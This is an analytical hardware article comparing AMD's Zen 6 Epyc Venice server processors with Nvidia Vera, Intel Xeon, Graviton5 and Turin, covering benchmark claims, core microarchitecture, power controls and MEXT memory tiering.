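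The estimate for Vera is much weaker. The factor of 1.63 comes from tests by Phoronix, a website that covers Linux hardware. Nvidia says the tests centred on the agent workloads that Vera was designed for, and HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* describes them as tightly constrained by Nvidia. AMD applied the average from those tests to databases, caches and web servers. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*, Vera beat the Xeon 6980P by 55 percent in the Phoronix tests, but in AMD's projection a Xeon server does about 1.7 times as much work as a Vera server. Different programs can produce such opposite results, so a factor measured on one set of programs may not hold for another.

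AMD's Venice rack has 2.08 times as many cores as the Vera rack in its comparison, so each Venice core must do 59 percent more work than a Vera core to deliver the projected 3.3 times the performance. AMD's July score on SPECrate 2026 instead puts Venice 23 percent behind Vera per core. With the June power figures, that score gives the Venice rack about 1.6 times the Vera rack's performance, compared with the 2.4 times AMD projected in June for the older SPECrate 2017. The two versions use different programs, but AMD probably also underestimated Vera's performance.

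AMD's separate per-core estimates don't fit the rack projection either. AMD expected Venice to beat Vera per core on SPECrate 2017 by 11 percent with 96 cores and by 27 percent with 64 cores. The rack figure for the same benchmark implies a 15 percent lead per core for the 256-core chip. That chip has less power for each core than the 96-core one, so it makes little sense for its per-core lead to be larger. AMD describes its estimates as a "directional comparison", and they are too rough for planning how many servers to buy.

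### The July measurements

AMD measured its July figures on actual chips, with one processor in each machine. It divided an agent's CPU work into five stages and chose a main benchmark or set of benchmarks for each. The results below come from AMD, and higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Venice 9996 | Turin 9965 | Xeon 6980P | Graviton5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX | Web requests answered per second, in millions | 28.8 | 24.3 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
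| TPCx-AI | Complete AI data-processing tasks per minute | 5,983 | 3,459 | 1,750 | 2,445 |
| FAISS | Searches per second for the most similar items | 751,453 | 472,079 | 316,069 | 119,179 |
| Business tools | Combined database score, in millions | 6.05 | 3.87 | 2.28 | 2.98 |
| Agent replay | Combined rate for five kinds of recorded agent work | 4.45 | 2.97 | 1.78 | 2.51 |

The 9996's geometric mean was 2.74 times the Xeon's, about 2.5 times Graviton5's and 1.5 times the 9965's. Vera wasn't in these tests.

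The agent replay is the test closest to what a sandbox server does. AMD gave a language model a task, recorded the commands it issued and turned them into a fixed script. It made five scripts this way, covering software development, compressing context, security signing, editing media and preparing documents for search. AMD ran all five at once, adding copies until the processor could do no more. Replaying a script removes the time an agent spends waiting for its model, so the test measures how much tool work a fully loaded processor completes, not how soon one agent finishes.

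The FAISS stage raises the 9996's average lead over Amazon's Graviton5 from about 2.0 to 2.5 times. Graviton5 ran at 38 percent of the Xeon's speed in that stage but was 31 to 51 percent faster than the Xeon in the other four. FAISS may be less well tuned for Graviton5.

The FAISS benchmark may also favour Venice over Turin. AMD searched a standard set of one million items using an index that compresses each item to about 64 bytes, so one copy takes about 64 MB. That fits in the 128 MB of L3 cache on a Venice CCD but not in the 32 MB on a Turin CCD. The benefit is uncertain because AMD ran several copies at once. A company searching billions of documents would rely much more on main memory.

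AMD tested the Xeon with ordinary memory at 6,400 million transfers per second, although the chip can use MRDIMMs at 8,800. This reduced the Xeon's maximum bandwidth by 27 percent. AMD also tested Venice without MRDIMMs, which reduced its maximum bandwidth by 37 percent, so the choice wasn't obviously unfair to Intel.

### Venice and Turin per core and per watt

The 9996 has a third more cores than the 9965 and a 20 percent higher power limit. Dividing each performance ratio by 1.33 gives the change per core, and dividing by 1.2 gives the change per watt. For NGINX, 28.8 ÷ 24.3 is 1.18, and 1.18 ÷ 1.33 is 0.89, so each core answers 11 percent fewer requests.

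The last row uses AMD's estimate of 4,900 for two 9996s on SPECrate 2017, against 3,240 for the best published result with two 9965s.

| Benchmark | Total | Per core | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX | +18% | −11% | −1% |
| TPCx-AI | +73% | +30% | +44% |
| FAISS | +59% | +19% | +33% |
| Business tools | +57% | +17% | +30% |
| Agent replay | +50% | +12% | +25% |
| Geometric mean of the five | +50% | +13% | +25% |
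| SPECrate 2017, estimated | +51% | +13% | +26% |

A gain of about 50 percent is well short of the 70 percent that AMD had forecast since June 2025, partly because Turin's scores have improved. A score of 4,900 would be a gain of 63 percent over the 3,000 that AMD cited earlier for two 9965s.

The average gain per core is also about the same as the increase in base clock, from 2.25 to 2.55 GHz. The chips may have run at other speeds during the tests, but these averages alone are weak evidence that a fully loaded Zen 6c core does more per clock cycle than a Zen 5c core. The gain per core is much larger in TPCx-AI, perhaps because that benchmark uses more of Venice's extra cache and memory bandwidth.

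NGINX handled fewer requests per core on processors with more cores, probably because all the cores share a limit. The 128-core Turin 9755 handled about 140,000 requests per core each second, the 192-core 9965 about 127,000 and the 256-core 9996 about 112,000. AMD kept the network and drives out of the measurement, so they aren't the cause. The operating system's network code or traffic between the chiplets could be, but AMD gave no explanation. An online shop with a separate database server would gain little by replacing its 9965 web servers with 9996s.

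In June AMD projected that a Venice server would answer about 1.67 times as many web requests as a Turin server. The July measurement was 1.18 times as many, although it used one processor instead of two. At that ratio, and with the June assumptions about power, a 100-kilowatt Venice rack would answer about 1 percent fewer requests than a Turin rack. Averaged over the five July tests, the Venice rack would do about 25 percent more work than the Turin rack, compared with the 39 percent more that AMD had projected for its six workloads.

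These calculations use the chips' power limits. If NGINX leaves parts of each core idle, either chip may use less power than its limit, so the real change in work per watt could differ from the table.

### SPECrate 2026 and the claim of 2.24 times Vera

SPEC CPU 2026 is a newer version of the benchmark suite that includes SPECrate. Its integer part has fourteen programs, including a chess engine, a database, a Python interpreter and two compilers. On 21 July Nvidia published a score of 925 for a server with two Vera processors. AMD then ran the same test on Venice with the same compiler and included the results in its July launch slides.

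Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* gives both of AMD's scores and explains that they are labeled "estimated" because they haven't gone through SPEC's official reporting process, although AMD did run the tests. The table also includes Nvidia's result for the 128-core Turin. Vera's score per watt assumes that both chips ran at their 450-watt maximum.

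| Two-processor server | Cores | Score | Score per core | Power limit | Score per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice 9996 | 512 | 2,070 | 4.04 | 1,200 W | 1.73 |
| Venice, 96-core high-frequency | 192 | 1,210 | 6.30 | 1,200 W | 1.01 |
| Vera | 176 | 925 | 5.26 | 900 W | 1.03 |
| Turin 9755 | 256 | 898 | 3.51 | 1,000 W | 0.90 |

The 9996 scores 2.24 times as high as Vera with 2.91 times as many cores, so its score per core is 77 percent of Vera's. Its score per watt is 68 percent higher. The 96-core Venice scores 20 percent higher than Vera per core but about 2 percent lower per watt. AMD's "1.2x" for the 96-core model's per-core lead is correct; Tom's Hardware got 18.8 percent because it rounded the scores before dividing.

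AMD's test chip had a 600-watt limit, which no 96-core model on the company's July list shared. The chip was probably an early version of the revised Epyc 9686F. AMD vice president Ravi Kuppuswamy said the company had expected a lead of at least 10 percent per core, close to its June estimate, and hadn't finished tuning. In November, Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* also put the 9686F ahead of Vera.

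The white paper of 18 September repeated the throughput comparison, putting Venice at 2.24 times Vera, and added a lead of 2.37 times over the Xeon 6980P. Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* notes that the SPECrate figures date from July, so the paper did not test the main claim again. For other comparisons with Vera, AMD combined results from different sources and sometimes used different major versions of the compiler. The largest lead it claimed was 3.4 times, according to TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026).

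### How test choices change the ratios

A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, and a compiler tuned for one chip can make the same program run faster on it. Nvidia and AMD both used version 15.2 of GCC, a free and widely used compiler. With it, the Turin 9755 scored 898, 3 percent below Vera. SPEC (2026) lists an official score of 985 for two 9755s, which would put Turin 6 percent ahead. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* reports other official results above 1,000 with AMD's own compiler. Server settings may account for some of the difference.

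GCC is a fair choice for a customer who compiles most software with it. Because AMD used GCC, its lead over Vera doesn't depend on its own compiler. But GCC complicates the comparison with Turin, because SPEC lists 1,210 for two 9965s, and similar official scores used AMD's compiler. The 9996's score of 2,070 is 71 percent higher. If GCC would lower the 9965's score about as much as it lowered the 9755's, the gain with the same compiler would be nearly 90 percent. The gain on SPECrate 2017 is only 51 percent, so the benchmark version also makes a large difference.

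The choice of model matters even more. AMD used its 256-core chip to claim 2.24 times Vera's throughput and its 96-core chip to claim 1.2 times Vera's speed per core. Both claims are true, but a customer can't get both results from the same processor. Nvidia made a similar choice when it compared Vera with the 9755, whose boost clock is only 4.1 GHz. Vera scored about 50 percent higher per core in that comparison. ServeTheHome suggests that the 64-core 9575F or the 96-core 9655 would have been a closer match for a chip built for fast cores. Vera has 24 more cores than the 9575F but beat it by only 10 percent overall in the Phoronix tests.

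Power limits affect a chip's total performance more than its performance per watt. If the score of the 400-watt Epyc 9956 falls in proportion to its base clock, two of these chips would score about 1,380, or 1.5 times Vera's score instead of 2.24 times. They would use slightly less power than two Veras. Programs limited mainly by memory speed would slow down less. These power limits exclude the memory modules. Vera's LPDDR5X needs less power than Venice's DDR5, so Venice's advantage per watt would probably be smaller in a comparison of whole servers.

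The SPECrate results above are for two processors, while the July agent tests used one, so calculating performance per core requires dividing the scores by different numbers of cores. A second processor nearly doubles a SPECrate score because the benchmark's copies run independently, but a database that shares data between the two processors would gain less because some requests have to cross between sockets.

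### Nvidia's claims and its reply to Venice

Nvidia mainly argues that an agent usually has to finish one step before starting the next, so faster cores make it finish sooner. In Nvidia's July results, Vera beat AMD's 9755 on every integer program when each chip ran only one copy. ServeTheHome calculated that Vera would still have led if the 9755 had run at 5 GHz.

Nvidia also tested a program that follows links through a large graph. Vera ran it 29.3 times as fast with 32 cores as with one, while the Epyc system's speedup was a little more than 10 times. The program constantly moves data between cores, which suits Vera's single die. Separate sandboxes share much less data, so the result is weak evidence of how well either processor would run them.

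After AMD published its Venice scores, Nvidia claimed that Vera delivers up to 1.5 times the performance per core of the 256-core Venice chip on four agent workloads, including compiling, checking code for errors and running Python. Across the whole SPECrate suite, Vera's performance per core is 1.3 times that of the 256-core chip but lower than that of AMD's 96-core model.

The 1.5 figure is also partly an estimate. Nvidia had AMD's overall score of 2,070 but no results for individual programs, so it divided the score among them according to its own measurements of Turin. That assumes Venice speeds up every program about equally, but gains vary by program even within the Turin generation. In SPEC's official results, the 9965 beats the 9755 by 23 percent overall, but by 8 percent on file compression and 33 percent on Python. Venice's gains may be just as uneven, because AMD changed the cache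 and memory as well as the core count. If Venice ran one of Nvidia's four programs 12 percent faster than Nvidia assumed, a lead of 1.5 times on that program would shrink to 1.34.

Nvidia argues for a single processor design, citing records of 163,594 agent sessions, more than 97 percent of which had a unique pattern of steps. It concludes that operators can't sensibly match different processors to different sessions. The variety alone doesn't support that conclusion. A large server runs hundreds of sessions at once, and their differences partly average out, so an operator could still decide how many fast and compact cores to buy.

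Faster cores also shorten only part of an agent's work. In the coding example based on measurements by Choi and colleagues, tools take 39 seconds of a 100-second request. The request would take 91 seconds if every tool ran 1.3 times as fast on Vera, and 87 seconds if every tool ran 1.5 times as fast. A developer waiting for an answer might notice the difference, but an operator running thousands of agents overnight would probably care more that a server with two 9996s completes 2.24 times as much work.

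Quartz also reports that, according to Nvidia, the cloud company DeepInfra ran up to 1.6 times as many agents at once on Vera as on "alternative CPUs", with orchestration up to 2.2 times as fast. Without the names and core counts of those processors, these figures aren't enough to determine how Vera compares with Venice.

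## The Zen 6 core and its power and memory features, disclosed in November 2026

AMD's July tests measured Venice's performance, but AMD had said little about the Zen 6 core. It explained the core at its In Depth event in Las Vegas, a few days before Chiappetta's report of 10 November 2026. AMD also announced how much more work the core does per clock cycle and described new features for managing power and memory.

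### The developer document of December 2025

On 17 December 2025 AMD had posted a manual titled "Performance Monitor Counters for AMD Family 1Ah Model 50h–57h Processors". Performance counters are small circuits that count events inside a core, such as idle cycles, and programmers use them to find out why their code is slow. Because the manual lists what the core can count, it also reveals parts of the core's design. HotHardware's *AMD Reveals New Zen 6 Details In First Official Document* (2025) highlighted the manual's references to arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a new tool for tracing how individual instructions use memory, and six separate integer schedulers, the queues where instructions wait for their data.

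The manual also showed eight dispatch slots per cycle, which the core's two threads compete for. Dispatch is the step at which a core passes decoded instructions on for execution. Tom's Hardware's *AMD publishes first Zen 6 document detailing ground-up redesign on 2nm process* concluded that Zen 6 was an "all-new design" rather than an evolution of Zen 4 and Zen 5.

The dispatch width doesn't support that conclusion, because Zen 5 also dispatched eight instructions per cycle, up from six in Zen 4, as readers pointed out below the article. Sharing a core between two threads isn't new either; Epyc processors have done it since 2017. AMD executives described Zen 5 as the bigger break. Chips and Cheese's *Zen 5’s 2-Ahead Branch Predictor Unit* quotes technology chief Mark Papermaster, who called Zen 5 "a ground-up redesign of the Zen architecture", and Mike Clark, AMD's lead Zen architect, who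 said it "set the table" for Zen 6.

The six schedulers are better evidence of a new design, because Zen 5 had a single scheduler for all its arithmetic units. But they are only one part of the core, and most of the changes AMD disclosed in November enlarge structures Zen 5 already had.

### An instruction's path through the core

Suppose the web shop's program adds up the prices in a customer's basket. For each item, the core loads a price from memory, adds it to the total, checks whether any items remain and, if so, jumps back to the start of the loop. A modern core works on hundreds of these instructions at once and executes each as soon as its data arrives, even if earlier instructions are still waiting.

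The Zen 6 figures below come from Wedelek (2026), in *Rzut okiem na najnowszą mikroarchitekturę AMD Zen 6/6C*.

| Part of the core | Zen 5 | Zen 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Return address stack | 52 entries | 64 entries |
| Op cache | 6K entries | 6.75K entries |
| Dispatch and retirement | 8 per cycle | 8 per cycle |
| Integer registers | 240 | 352 |
| Integer arithmetic units | 6 | 6 |
| Reorder buffer | 448 entries | 640 entries |
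| L1 cache, instructions and data | 32 KB and 48 KB | 32 KB and 48 KB |
| L2 cache | 1 MB | 1 MB |

**Branch prediction.** The core predicts whether a loop will repeat, because waiting for the result would leave most of its circuits idle. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards the work it did on the wrong path. Zen 6 has improved prediction tables, longer prediction queues and a shorter delay after a wrong prediction. Its return address stack, which records where the program should continue after each function call, is also larger. Wedelek lists two taken branches per cycle among the improvements, but Zen 5's "2-ahead" predictor could already handle two.

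A shorter delay helps a little in most programs. Suppose a core completes two instructions per cycle, mispredicts a branch once every 200 instructions and loses 15 cycles each time. Those 200 instructions then take 115 cycles. Cutting the loss to 13 cycles would make the program run about 2 percent faster. Agents' code is full of branches, so it would probably gain more.

**Fetch and decode.** The core fetches up to 64 bytes of instructions per cycle. An x86 instruction can be anywhere from 1 to 15 bytes long, so finding where each one starts takes work. The op cache saves this work by storing instructions the core has already decoded, and the basket loop would run from this cache after its first pass. Wedelek gives a maximum of 18 operations per cycle for this part of the core. Dispatch accepts only eight, so 18 is probably the rate at which the op cache can refill an empty queue.

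Instructions that aren't in the op cache go through the decoders. Zen 5 introduced a second decode pipeline, according to TechInsights' *AMD’s Zen 5 Boosts Execution, Data Bandwidth*, and each pipeline handles four instructions per cycle. According to a reader's comment below Wedelek's article, a single thread can use both pipelines on Zen 6 but not on Zen 5. If that is right, programs too large for the op cache would benefit even when only one thread is active.

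**Dispatch.** The core sends eight operations per cycle to the execution units. It first gives each result its own physical register, so one pass through a loop doesn't have to wait for a register that the previous pass is still using. Zen 6 has 47 percent more integer registers than Zen 5. It can also fuse more pairs of instructions, such as a comparison and the jump that depends on it, into a single operation. Eight operations can therefore represent more than eight of the program's instructions.

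**Execution.** Each addition waits in a scheduler until its input arrives and then goes to one of six arithmetic units. Wedelek describes "96 shared" and "48 dedicated" units, but these must be scheduler entries, since the core has only six arithmetic units. The numbers fit the developer document well. Six schedulers with 24 entries each hold 144 instructions in total, which is the sum of 96 and 48, and four of them would supply the 96 entries that arithmetic shares with address calculation.

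Zen 5's schedulers also held 144 instructions in total, 88 for arithmetic and 56 for addresses, so AMD seems to have divided the space differently without adding to it. According to HotHardware, a large scheduler takes time and power to check many waiting instructions every cycle, while small schedulers are faster, but one can fill up while the arithmetic unit next to it is idle.

**Loads and stores.** The core can start up to four loads and two stores per cycle, as in Zen 5. AMD enlarged the queue for unfinished loads to 80 entries and the queue for unfinished stores to 128. The core can therefore request later data while earlier data is still on its way from memory.

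**Retirement.** Instructions finish out of order, but the core makes their results final in program order, up to eight per cycle. Until then, each instruction occupies a place in the reorder buffer. When the oldest instruction is waiting for memory, the buffer fills up behind it and the core eventually stalls.

The larger buffer lets the core keep working for longer while it waits for memory. At 4.1 GHz and two instructions per cycle, Zen 5's 448 entries would fill in about 55 nanoseconds and Zen 6's 640 in about 78. A main memory access takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, so Zen 6 can do other work for most of that time. When both threads are active, each has only part of the buffer and stops sooner, although the other thread may be able to continue.

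### What Zen 6c gives up

Zen 6c has the same design as Zen 6, including the dispatch width and the L2 cache, and runs the same programs, but its top speed is lower. In AMD's July figures for SP7, the fastest Zen 6c model boosts to 4.1 GHz and the fastest Zen 6 models to 5.0 GHz, 22 percent more. Circuits that run at very high clock speeds need larger transistors and more space between parts, so a lower target speed lets AMD pack the same logic more tightly.

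The lower maximum clock speed has little effect on a busy server, because the power limit already holds a fully loaded Epyc 9996 to around 2.55 GHz. It matters when only a few cores are busy, or for software that depends on one fast thread.

The largest Zen 6c models don't give up any L3 cache per core. Wedelek describes the 128 MB on a Zen 6c CCD as one cache that all 32 cores share. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5* mentions reports that it is split into two 64 MB halves, so the layout is still uncertain.

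Wedelek also says that AMD makes both cores on N2P, the faster version of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. This would clarify AMD's vague wording about the process, but in the same article Wedelek puts the I/O dies on a 3-nanometre process, whereas AMD gives 6 nanometres in its launch slides. The N2P detail is plausible but needs confirmation from AMD.

### AVX-512 and the new number formats

Vector instructions apply one operation to many numbers at once. AVX-512, the widest set on x86 processors, works on 512 bits at a time, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 5 Technical Deep Dive*, Zen 4 processed each 512-bit vector in two 256-bit halves, and Zen 5 introduced circuits that handle all 512 bits together. Zen 6 keeps that width and can load two full vectors per cycle.

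The main addition is arithmetic on FP16, a 16-bit format for fractional numbers. A vector holds 32 FP16 numbers, twice as many as 32-bit numbers, so HotHardware expected up to double the performance in some AI work. Turin already supports another 16-bit format, BF16, so a model that uses BF16 wouldn't get that doubling. FP16 is more precise than BF16 but covers a smaller range.

The new instructions help only software that uses them. AMD's *ZenDNN 6.0* (2026), an update to its library for running AI models on CPUs, added FP16 versions of the main operations in July. AMD called this "functional support" and published speed tests only for Turin, so the tests don't show how much FP16 helps on Venice.

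Zen 6 also has four pipelines for multiplying and adding 8-bit integers, compared with two in Zen 5. Many compressed AI models use these integers. If each pipeline is 512 bits wide, a core can multiply and add 256 pairs per cycle, up from 128. The core can still load only two vectors per cycle, so a program has to reuse data already in registers to keep all four pipelines busy.

Zen 6 adds bit matrix multiply instructions, which multiply grids of ones and zeros. This calculation is common in error-correcting codes and some encryption. AMD's white paper lists support for ACE as a future feature. ACE is a planned x86 extension for the matrix arithmetic in AI models. For now, large models will still run far better on GPUs.

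### AMD's 27 percent IPC claim

AMD says a Zen 6c core completes 27 percent more instructions per cycle than a Zen 5 core. Rißka's *AMD Zen 6* reports a gain of about 20 percent in ordinary applications and 31 percent in AI-focused ones. For those two figures to average 27, AI tests must have made up nearly two thirds of the set. The 20 percent figure is therefore a better guide for a company that runs databases and web servers. AMD also gave slightly different numbers during the event.

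The test setup was unusual. Clark said AMD compared 16 Zen 6c cores on one 32-core CCD with 16 Zen 5 cores spread over two CCDs. Rißka suspects that companies depart from the usual method only when doing so produces a larger number, but concedes that no perfectly matched comparison exists, because the CCDs differ so much.

Cache is the main problem with this comparison. The 16 active Zen 6c cores shared up to 128 MB of L3, or 8 MB each, while the Zen 5 cores had 64 MB in two separate pools, or 4 MB each. On a fully loaded 9996, each core's share falls to 4 MB, so some of the 27 percent gain may disappear. The Zen 5 cores also had an advantage, because two CCDs have two sets of links to memory.

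AMD's estimates for whole servers are less certain. Its claim of "up to 1.8X" comes from its product overview, which compares an estimated SPECrate 2017 score of 4,900 for two 9996s with 2,740 for two Turin 9965s. The second row below uses the best published 9965 score instead of 2,740.

| Score for two 9965s | Venice's total gain | Gain per core | Gain per core at equal base clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
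| 2,740, AMD's measurement | 79% | 34% | 18% |
| 3,240, best published | 51% | 13% | 0% |

Clock speeds during these runs may have differed from the base clocks, and AMD used a newer version of its compiler for Venice than in its own 9965 test. Even so, neither row comes close to 27 percent. Zen 6c is probably much better than its predecessor when it has plenty of cache and memory bandwidth, but only somewhat better when it shares them with 255 other cores.

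### The October Geekbench leak

Outsiders had already tried to estimate the IPC gain. In October 2026 an enthusiast known as HXL found a result for the 9996 from Geekbench 7, a benchmark anyone can run. Another enthusiast, "three twenty six", compared it with a Ryzen 7 9700X, an eight-core Zen 5 desktop chip, at the same clock speed. Tom's Hardware took the single-thread results as a hint of a 24 percent IPC gain, but warned of "many confounding factors" and noted that another estimate was 15 percent.

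Running both chips at the same clock speed makes the comparison fairer, because a faster clock doesn't make memory respond sooner. If a core at 5 GHz spends 20 percent of its time waiting for memory, slowing it to 4 GHz would reduce its speed by about 17 percent, not 20. Dividing its 5 GHz score by the clock speed would therefore understate how much it does per cycle at 4 GHz. The two chips still differ in cache and memory. The busy Epyc core has at least 64 MB of L3 cache almost to itself, twice as much as an eight-core Zen 5 CCD holds. Server memory usually responds more slowly than desktop memory, which would lower the Epyc's score.

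The leak gives very little information about how much work a server can do, because the test uses only one of the Epyc's 256 cores. That core runs near its maximum clock speed and has the memory channels almost to itself. If every core were busy, they would all run more slowly and share the power, cache and memory bandwidth.

A single-thread test also does not measure the effect of simultaneous multithreading. ITdaily reports AMD's claim that running a second thread on a core raises performance by 30 to 50 percent on the stop-and-start Python code that agents produce. An operator who wants to know how many agents a server can run needs a test that keeps all 512 threads busy.

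### UPP, UBPS and FAST

StorageReview describes three new power controls in Venice. They are most useful to operators who have reached the limit of the power a rack can supply.

**UPP** combines the power budgets of the processor and its memory modules. Suppose an operator budgets 600 watts for a processor and 160 for its memory. A program that mostly calculates may leave 100 watts of the memory budget unused, and one that mostly waits for data may not need the full processor budget. With UPP, the operator could set a joint limit of 700 watts, shared as each program requires. If only these two parts drew power, 100 kilowatts would supply 142 processors instead of 131, but programs that need full power for both would slow down.

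**UBPS** limits power when the server is lightly loaded. Normally, a few busy cores raise their clock speeds to use the power that idle cores leave unused. As a rule of thumb, a core's power rises with the cube of its clock speed, so a core at 4.1 GHz uses about four times as much power as one at 2.55 GHz. A quarter of the cores running at 4.1 GHz could draw about as much power as all of them running at 2.55 GHz.

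That makes it hard to predict a rack's power use from how busy it is. Turning UBPS on removes the extra speed but makes power rise steadily with the load. An online shop's pages might then load more slowly at night, when few customers are visiting, so its operator may prefer to switch UBPS off. A cloud company with thousands of servers on a fixed power supply would have more reason to leave it on. UBPS could lower single-thread benchmark scores, so reviewers should state whether it was on.

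**FAST** lets some cores run at a high clock speed while the others run more slowly. Without it, background jobs can use up power that urgent work needs. If the 256 cores share 500 watts, each gets about 2 watts. If the operator gives 64 priority cores 3 watts each, the other 192 get about 1.6 watts each. By the same cube rule, the priority cores would run about 15 percent faster and the rest about 6 percent slower, and total clock speed would fall by only 1 percent.

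An operator could run a database on the fast cores and overnight reports on the slower ones. For agents, the program that manages every session could run on fast cores and the sandboxes on slower ones. This works only if the operating system sends each job to the right kind of core.

### MEXT: using flash to save on memory

A Venice server needs a lot of DRAM, the type of chip used for main memory. AMD's *Making Flash Work Like DRAM* describes DRAM as extremely expensive and scarce. AMD acquired MEXT, whose software moves part of a program's memory to cheaper flash storage. MEXT was founded in 2023, according to Fierce Network's *AMD tackles memory bottleneck with MEXT acquisition*.

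Programs rarely use all their memory at once. MEXT finds pages (small blocks of memory) that a program hasn't touched recently and moves them to a flash drive. An AI model tracks which pages the program uses, predicts which ones it will need next and copies them back in advance. If the prediction fails, the program has to wait while MEXT fetches the missing page. MEXT also brings back related pages at the same time.

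Operating systems have long been able to move data from memory to a drive, a technique called swapping, but they mostly fetch a page after the program has asked for it, which is slow. The talk *Radical Reduction in Computing Costs With AI-Powered Predictive Memory* (Smerdon, 2025) gave typical waits of 100 nanoseconds for DRAM and 50 microseconds for flash, 500 times as long. If one memory access in 10,000 had to wait for flash, the average wait would rise from 100 to about 105 nanoseconds. At one in 1,000, it would be about 150 nanoseconds, so the predictions have to be right almost every time.

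Tom's Hardware describes Venice's MEXT support as "preliminary". AMD claims 95 percent of normal performance with half the DRAM, which is close to the test results that Smerdon, then MEXT's chief executive, had presented a year earlier. MEXT compared a machine that had 64 GB of DRAM with one that had 32 GB of DRAM and 32 GB of flash. On the second machine, Redis and Memcached, which keep frequently used data in memory, and the graph database Neo4j reached 94 to 96 percent of their performance on the first. With 16 GB of DRAM, Neo4j fell to 87 percent.

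These are the company's own results for three programs on small machines. AMD says MEXT is most useful for work that needs more than 64 GB, but the tests did not go above that size. An average can also hide a few very slow requests, which matter to a shop's customers. Programs that constantly read all their data, such as some scientific simulations, would probably do much worse, because they leave few pages unused.

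Smerdon illustrated the savings with a 256 GB cloud machine that cost $1,740 a month. Replacing half the DRAM with flash cut the price to $893, including MEXT's fee. The calculation depends on 2025 cloud prices, so a company that buys its own servers would need to calculate its savings separately.

MEXT needs Linux, a dedicated flash drive and two CPU cores, and the operator has to turn off ordinary swapping. Two cores are less than 1 percent of the cores in a 9996 but a quarter of those in the smallest Venice chip. MEXT doesn't depend on Venice's hardware, and Smerdon's version also ran on Intel and Arm processors, so MEXT isn't a reason to choose Venice unless AMD restricts it.

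A buyer who relies on MEXT should choose smaller memory modules rather than fewer. Sixteen 64 GB modules provide half the capacity of sixteen 128 GB modules but still fill all of SP7's memory channels. Eight 128 GB modules would provide the same reduced capacity but only half the bandwidth.

Coding agents look like a good match for MEXT, since each sandbox holds memory while it waits for a model or a person. But it is hard to predict from memory use alone when a reply will end the wait, so an agent's first steps after a long pause may be slow. TideSand, the agent software Li and colleagues built, has an advantage because it tracks when each agent is waiting for its model.

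## Tests of the first chips by outside reviewers, November 2026

Until November 2026, nearly every performance figure for Venice came from AMD or Nvidia. On 10 November, the day the SP7 models became generally available, Tom's Hardware published tests of two of them, the 256-core Epyc 9996 and the 96-core 9686F. A server with two 9996s, which runs 1,024 threads, was up to 93 percent faster than its Turin predecessor. The 9686F outperformed Nvidia's Vera.

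Dell, which makes Venice servers, has also submitted official results to SPEC, the organisation behind the SPECrate benchmark. Dell measured how fast a server finishes one program at a time, a task where hundreds of cores help much less.

### What a gain of 93 percent means

The tests by Tom's Hardware covered Python, memory, compression, rendering, Java, databases, scientific computing and compilation, and included estimated SPEC scores. The 93 percent gain is the largest, so it is a poor guide to what a typical program would gain.

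The closest Turin equivalent is a server with two 192-core Epyc 9965s. Two 9996s have a third more cores, so their total gain of 93 percent is a gain of 45 percent per core. The 9996's base clock is 13 percent higher, which leaves about 28 percent more work per clock cycle, close to the 27 percent that AMD claims for the Zen 6c core. Performance per watt, based on the chips' power limits, is 61 percent higher.

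This calculation assumes that the chips' actual speeds were in the same ratio as their base clocks. An earlier test of Turin supports that assumption. heise online's *AMD Epyc 9005 server CPU* measured 32.8 trillion 64-bit floating-point calculations per second on two 9965s and 26.3 trillion on two 128-core 9755s. A Zen 5 core can do 32 of these calculations per cycle, so the 9965s must have averaged at least 2.67 GHz and the 9755s at least 3.21 GHz. Each speed is 19 percent above that chip's base clock.

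AMD's IPC claim looks attainable on a fully loaded server, at least in the best case. But in AMD's own July tests, the average gain per core was no larger than the increase in base clock.

Faster memory could explain part of the 93 percent gain. Venice has 67 percent more memory bandwidth than Turin with ordinary DDR5 and 167 percent more with MRDIMMs. A program limited purely by bandwidth could therefore gain at most about 67 percent on ordinary modules. A 93 percent gain would require MRDIMMs or some contribution from the larger cache and the new cores.

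### Which programs have the most to gain

Sharing memory channels among many cores slows some programs but hardly affects others. Readers can tell them apart using SPEC's official Turin results, which list how long the copies of each SPECrate program took.

SPEC (2026) lists times for a server with one 96-core Epyc 9655 and another with two 9755s. Both servers ran two copies per core. The two models have the same amount of L3 cache per core and twelve memory channels each, so the main difference is that each core in the 9755 has a quarter less memory bandwidth.

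| Program | Type of work | One 9655, 192 copies | Two 9755s, 512 copies | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | Compiling | 426 s | 484 s | 14% |
| zstd | Compression | 466 s | 519 s | 11% |
| Cppcheck | Checking code for errors | 197 s | 219 s | 11% |
| LLVM | Compiling | 256 s | 275 s | 7% |
| SQLite | Database | 350 s | 371 s | 6% |
| Stockfish | Chess | 261 s | 269 s | 3% |
| CPython | Running Python | 219 s | 219 s | 0% |

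Python took exactly the same time on both servers, so the cores were probably running at similar speeds. The extra time for compiling, compression and code checking therefore comes mostly from waiting for memory.

The 192-core 9965 made this problem worse, because each of its cores has a third less memory bandwidth than a 9755 core and half as much L3 cache. Going by the official scores that SPEC lists for two 9965s, each compression copy took about 723 seconds:

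519 s × (768 copies ÷ 512 copies) × (635 ÷ 684) = 723 s

The 9755s scored 635 in compression and the 9965s scored 684, but each copy of the compression test took 39 percent longer on the 9965s. Each copy of the Python test took only about 13 percent longer. The 9965's lower base clock could account for a slowdown of up to 20 percent, which is enough to explain the Python result but only about half of the slowdown in compression.

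Venice reverses the 9965's cuts to cache and memory bandwidth per core. Each core in the 9996 has as much L3 cache as a 9755 core and, with MRDIMMs, a third more memory bandwidth. If each copy ran as fast on two 9996s as on two 9755s, a two-9996 server running 1,024 copies would do 86 percent more compression than two 9965s, but only about 50 percent more Python work. The 9996's base clock is 6 percent lower than the 9755's, which would reduce both figures, and its higher IPC would raise them.

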